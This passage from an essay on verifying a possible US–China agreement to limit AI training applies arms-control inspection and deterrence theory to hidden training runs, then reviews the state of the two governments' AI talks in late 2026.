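| 10 | 10 months | 7 months | 20% |
| 40 | 3.3 years | 17 months | 50% |
| 360 | 30 years | 3.2 years | 90% |
| 3,960 | 330 years | 5.2 years | 99% |

If an AI lead stays constant, hardly any realistic violation requires a 90% chance of detection to deter it, but if the lead grows over time, a violation that gains three years does. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and that uncertainty matters more than any about the inspectors' instruments.

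The terms of the agreement also affect how much a state gains by cheating. A small hidden project will probably fall behind if the agreement lets a rival keep developing AI under monitoring, but it has no competition if the agreement stops all training. A complete pause may be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development, but it makes cheating more valuable.

The prospect of a lasting lead could also keep the leading state from signing an agreement at all. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US–China agreement under which each side declares any training run above a certain size and opens it to monitoring. Both sides can keep building AI, and each gets warning of the other's progress. Daley thinks this bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A side that does expect this would only weaken its own position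 by warning its rival.

Detection may also come too late to take the gain away. A developer that has copied the weights of a finished model can keep using them after inspectors find out. If the violator keeps half of its gain and other governments impose a punishment of 40, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation rises only from 20% to 22% for a gain of 10, but from 50% to 67% for a gain of 40. Above a gain of 80, even certain detection doesn't deter, because the half that the violator keeps exceeds the punishment.

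### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection does not deter anyone who expects to gain even if caught. His RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) discusses four possible consequences of detection: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. The better-known version is his January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

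*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) compared Iklé's article with forty years of practice. Iklé had expected world opinion to deter little, because people forget, and sanctions to deter cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He thought that restoring the military balance would not deter much either, because a violator that escaped detection would gain an advantage and one that was caught would be no worse off than without a treaty ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). To deter violations, the injured country had to be ready to do more than restore the balance, which meant paying for a larger military and risking a faster arms race.

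The penalty in the formula is the loss compared with complying, not with having no agreement, so it includes any benefit the state loses when the agreement collapses. If that benefit is worth 5 and an undetected violation gains 10, the threshold is 10/15, or 67%. Treating "even" as a penalty of zero would put the threshold at 100%, which is a little too pessimistic for such a state. Restoration can therefore deter a state that values the agreement, but not one that signed only to hold its rival back.

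Deterrence is much weaker when the response to a detected violation is uncertain. With a 90% chance of detection and a certain response, the penalty has to be at least a ninth of the gain to deter a violation. If governments respond to only half of the violations they detect, the penalty has to be at least about 1.2 times the gain, eleven times as much.

Iraq and North Korea are the usual evidence that governments fail to respond. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its banned weapons, and it backed its inspectors for several years. Then, in Roberts's account, some permanent members began to put the oil trade first. American leaders also hinted that sanctions would remain until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors found no banned weapons. A state has no reason to comply if sanctions will stay in place either way. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the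 Council enough to rule out military action.

Roberts sees no room for dispute about North Korea's violation. But China had ruled out sanctions, and neither China nor Russia would support a war. In 1994 the United States settled for a deal that gave North Korea benefits in return for giving up its alleged weapons programme, though the American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea. The deal did not last, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

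After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Iraq had largely disarmed without convincing its enemies, so the inspections failed to reassure them at least as much as they failed to deter Iraq.

Neither country was a great power, and great powers have a mixed record of correcting violations. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, then corrected the violation. Russia later deployed a missile prohibited by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States left that treaty in 2019. Two cases are too few to estimate how often great powers back down.

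There is also reason to expect a stronger response to violations of an AI agreement. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's, because the weapons didn't threaten them. If China or the United States broke an AI agreement, the other would have the most to fear and could act without the Security Council's permission.

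### What a rival could do

The rival's simplest response to a violation is to resume its own training. This needs no allies, and it works best if inspectors find the violation early and the rival's data centers still work. But the rival then also loses the benefits of the agreement. If those are worth 5 units to it, it may prefer to overlook a violation that does it 2 units of harm, and a violator can exploit this by cheating a little at a time.

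Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, starting with steps such as more intensive inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. The injured government would then have less to decide during a crisis, though it would still have to be willing to impose the penalty.

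Trade gives the United States and China something to withhold from each other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that in September 2026 the two governments extended a trade truce by two months and were still working on tariff cuts covering roughly $30 billion of goods. But sanctions invite retaliation. Wu also reports that when the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports, and Washington was still trying to restore normal shipments more than a year later.

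Cutting off chip sales may be the most fitting penalty, since a state that loses its supply also loses some of its ability to go on cheating. But the United States already restricts what it sells to China, so the penalty is only the additional loss. Suppose full access to American chips is worth 30 to China and existing controls already deny it 20 of that. Cutting off the rest is then a penalty of 10. The United States could strengthen the threat by relaxing its controls while China complies, but China would then have more chips to hide. The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

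### When both sides inspect

The United States and China would inspect each other, which changes the reasons for cheating. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that signatories who can't verify each other's compliance have an incentive to assume the worst and cheat too.

The threshold also applies to a state that cheats out of fear, because avoiding a loss counts as a gain. Suppose a state does not want to lead, but would lose 100 if its rival secretly pulled ahead and it had no programme of its own. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival is cheating, a secret programme that prevents this loss is worth 10 to it as insurance. With a penalty of 40, the threshold is 20%, the same as for the ambitious state in the running example.

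Now suppose inspectors who would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time report finding nothing. The chance that the rival is cheating falls to about 2%, the insurance is worth 2.2, and the threshold drops to 5%. Inspecting the rival can thus make the state's own compliance easier to secure. But if an unexplained alarm raises the state's estimate to 50%, its threshold rises to 56% and its compliance becomes harder to secure.

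The drawback is that the inspectors examining each side work for its main competitor. Daley points out that even summary reports, read as a series, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data later, with better AI. The leading state has more secrets to lose, so the same inspections may harm it much more than its rival.

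Both sides would have to guess at each other's payoffs. Suppose an inspector thinks its rival's gain has a 40% chance of being a quarter of the penalty, a 30% chance of equaling it, a 20% chance of being nine times as large and a 10% chance of being ninety-nine times as large. A 50% chance of detection then has a 70% chance of deterring the rival, and a 90% chance of detection has a 90% chance of doing so.

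In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) divides possible rivals into those that always comply, those that always violate and those that verification can deter. If the deterrable kind is likely enough, the inspector should set its alarm threshold to deter violations. Otherwise, it should give up on deterrence and set the threshold according to how likely a violation is. As it becomes more likely that the rival always complies, the best policy approaches no verification.

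Weissenberger saw this as timely because some American experts were arguing that better relations with the Soviet Union made strict verification less necessary. Revelations of a secret Soviet biological weapons programme followed soon afterwards. An inspector that relaxes verification because it trusts its partner runs a risk if it has misjudged that partner.

A rival state may not have a single set of payoffs. Laboratories, cloud companies, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would all help carry out an AI agreement, and Daley notes that each has its own secrets and incentives. If a laboratory or a military office gains 10 from a violation but bears only 5 of the country's penalty of 40, the chance of detection needed to deter it is 67% instead of 20%. The government might comply while one of its agencies cheats. National laws that punish the people responsible would help, provided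 the government is willing to enforce them against its own military.

The inspecting government may be just as divided. O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different beliefs. Suppose a check raises an alarm in 50% of violations and 5% of compliant cases. After an alarm, an official who had put the chance of a violation at 2% should raise it to 17%, while one who had put it at 30% should raise it to 81%.

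Better instruments don't necessarily settle such arguments. In one of O'Neill's examples, improving a test raises its detection rate from 30% to 76% and lowers its false alarm rate from 20% to 10%.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation before the test | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after an alarm | 63% | 50% |

After an alarm from the improved test, the inspector is less certain that the other side cheated, because the better test made cheating less likely in the first place. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) found a related paradox. Inspectors use verification technology less often as it improves, because more accurate methods can deter violations with fewer visits.

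Inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits to an announced plan, would also be harder between rivals. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, found that both sides generally do better if the inspector can make this commitment credible and its detection probability is high enough. O'Neill doubts that states can commit themselves credibly, because the inspector would sometimes have to accuse its partner without believing the accusation. This objection seems stronger against automatic accusations than against automatic visits, because a government can more easily agree to a random draw that sends inspectors to a data center than to a rule that makes it end a treaty.

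### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, under which inspectors would visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. According to O'Neill, concern over the value of each inspection shaped the early work of Dresher, Maschler and Harold Kuhn, three of the founders of inspection theory.

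The sampling formula gives some idea of what was at stake. Suppose there are 70 unexplained tremors a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always identifies a test:

| | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting one secret test | 4% | 10% |
| Penalty needed to deter it | 22 times the gain | 9 times the gain |
| Chance of detecting a series of five | 20% | 42% |
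| Penalty needed to deter it | 4 times the gain | 1.4 times the gain |

Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better than this. But the choice between three and seven inspections would still depend on how many tests a cheating state would need and how much it would fear exposure, and seismologists cannot determine either.

Daley also concludes from the history that each number was a political judgment about how much remaining doubt a government should accept. Technical evidence limits the reasonable range, but people can use real uncertainty selectively. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen if the state were caught.

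American standards for verification also changed while the instruments stayed the same. O'Neill recounts that the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification good enough to allow a timely response to militarily significant cheating, whereas the Reagan administration wanted strict compliance with every provision and as little ambiguity as possible. Seven inspections might have met the older standard if only a series of tests, rather than a single test, counted as militarily significant, but they would have failed the newer one.

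Negotiators of an AI agreement would similarly have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects these decisions to reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a state to limit access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

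To slow this cycle, Daley would first design the monitoring so that it reveals little beyond whether a state is complying, and so that the inspected state can check what the other side has collected. Experts would also test claims about possible evasion under conditions agreed in advance, and the two sides would test candidate systems together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but took two decades, which is far too long for AI. Joint testing could at least narrow the disagreement over what inspectors can find. Using the deterrence formula can narrow it further, because each side has to state how large a gain and penalty it is assuming.

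### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have announced no limit on training and no inspections. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold talks on AI in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

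Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is close to the case Daley worries about, in which the leading state values its lead too highly to accept monitoring.

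In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Checking such a promise would be very hard because an inspector would have to know how each military makes its decisions.

The alert channel cannot verify compliance either, because a government secretly breaking an agreement would not report itself. If there were an agreement, the channel could still be useful, for example by letting the two sides quickly explain a false alarm before fear of cheating spread. As of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The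 September proposal also left out chip export controls, which may be Washington's strongest means of rewarding compliance or punishing a violation, so the two governments have yet to discuss them in these talks.
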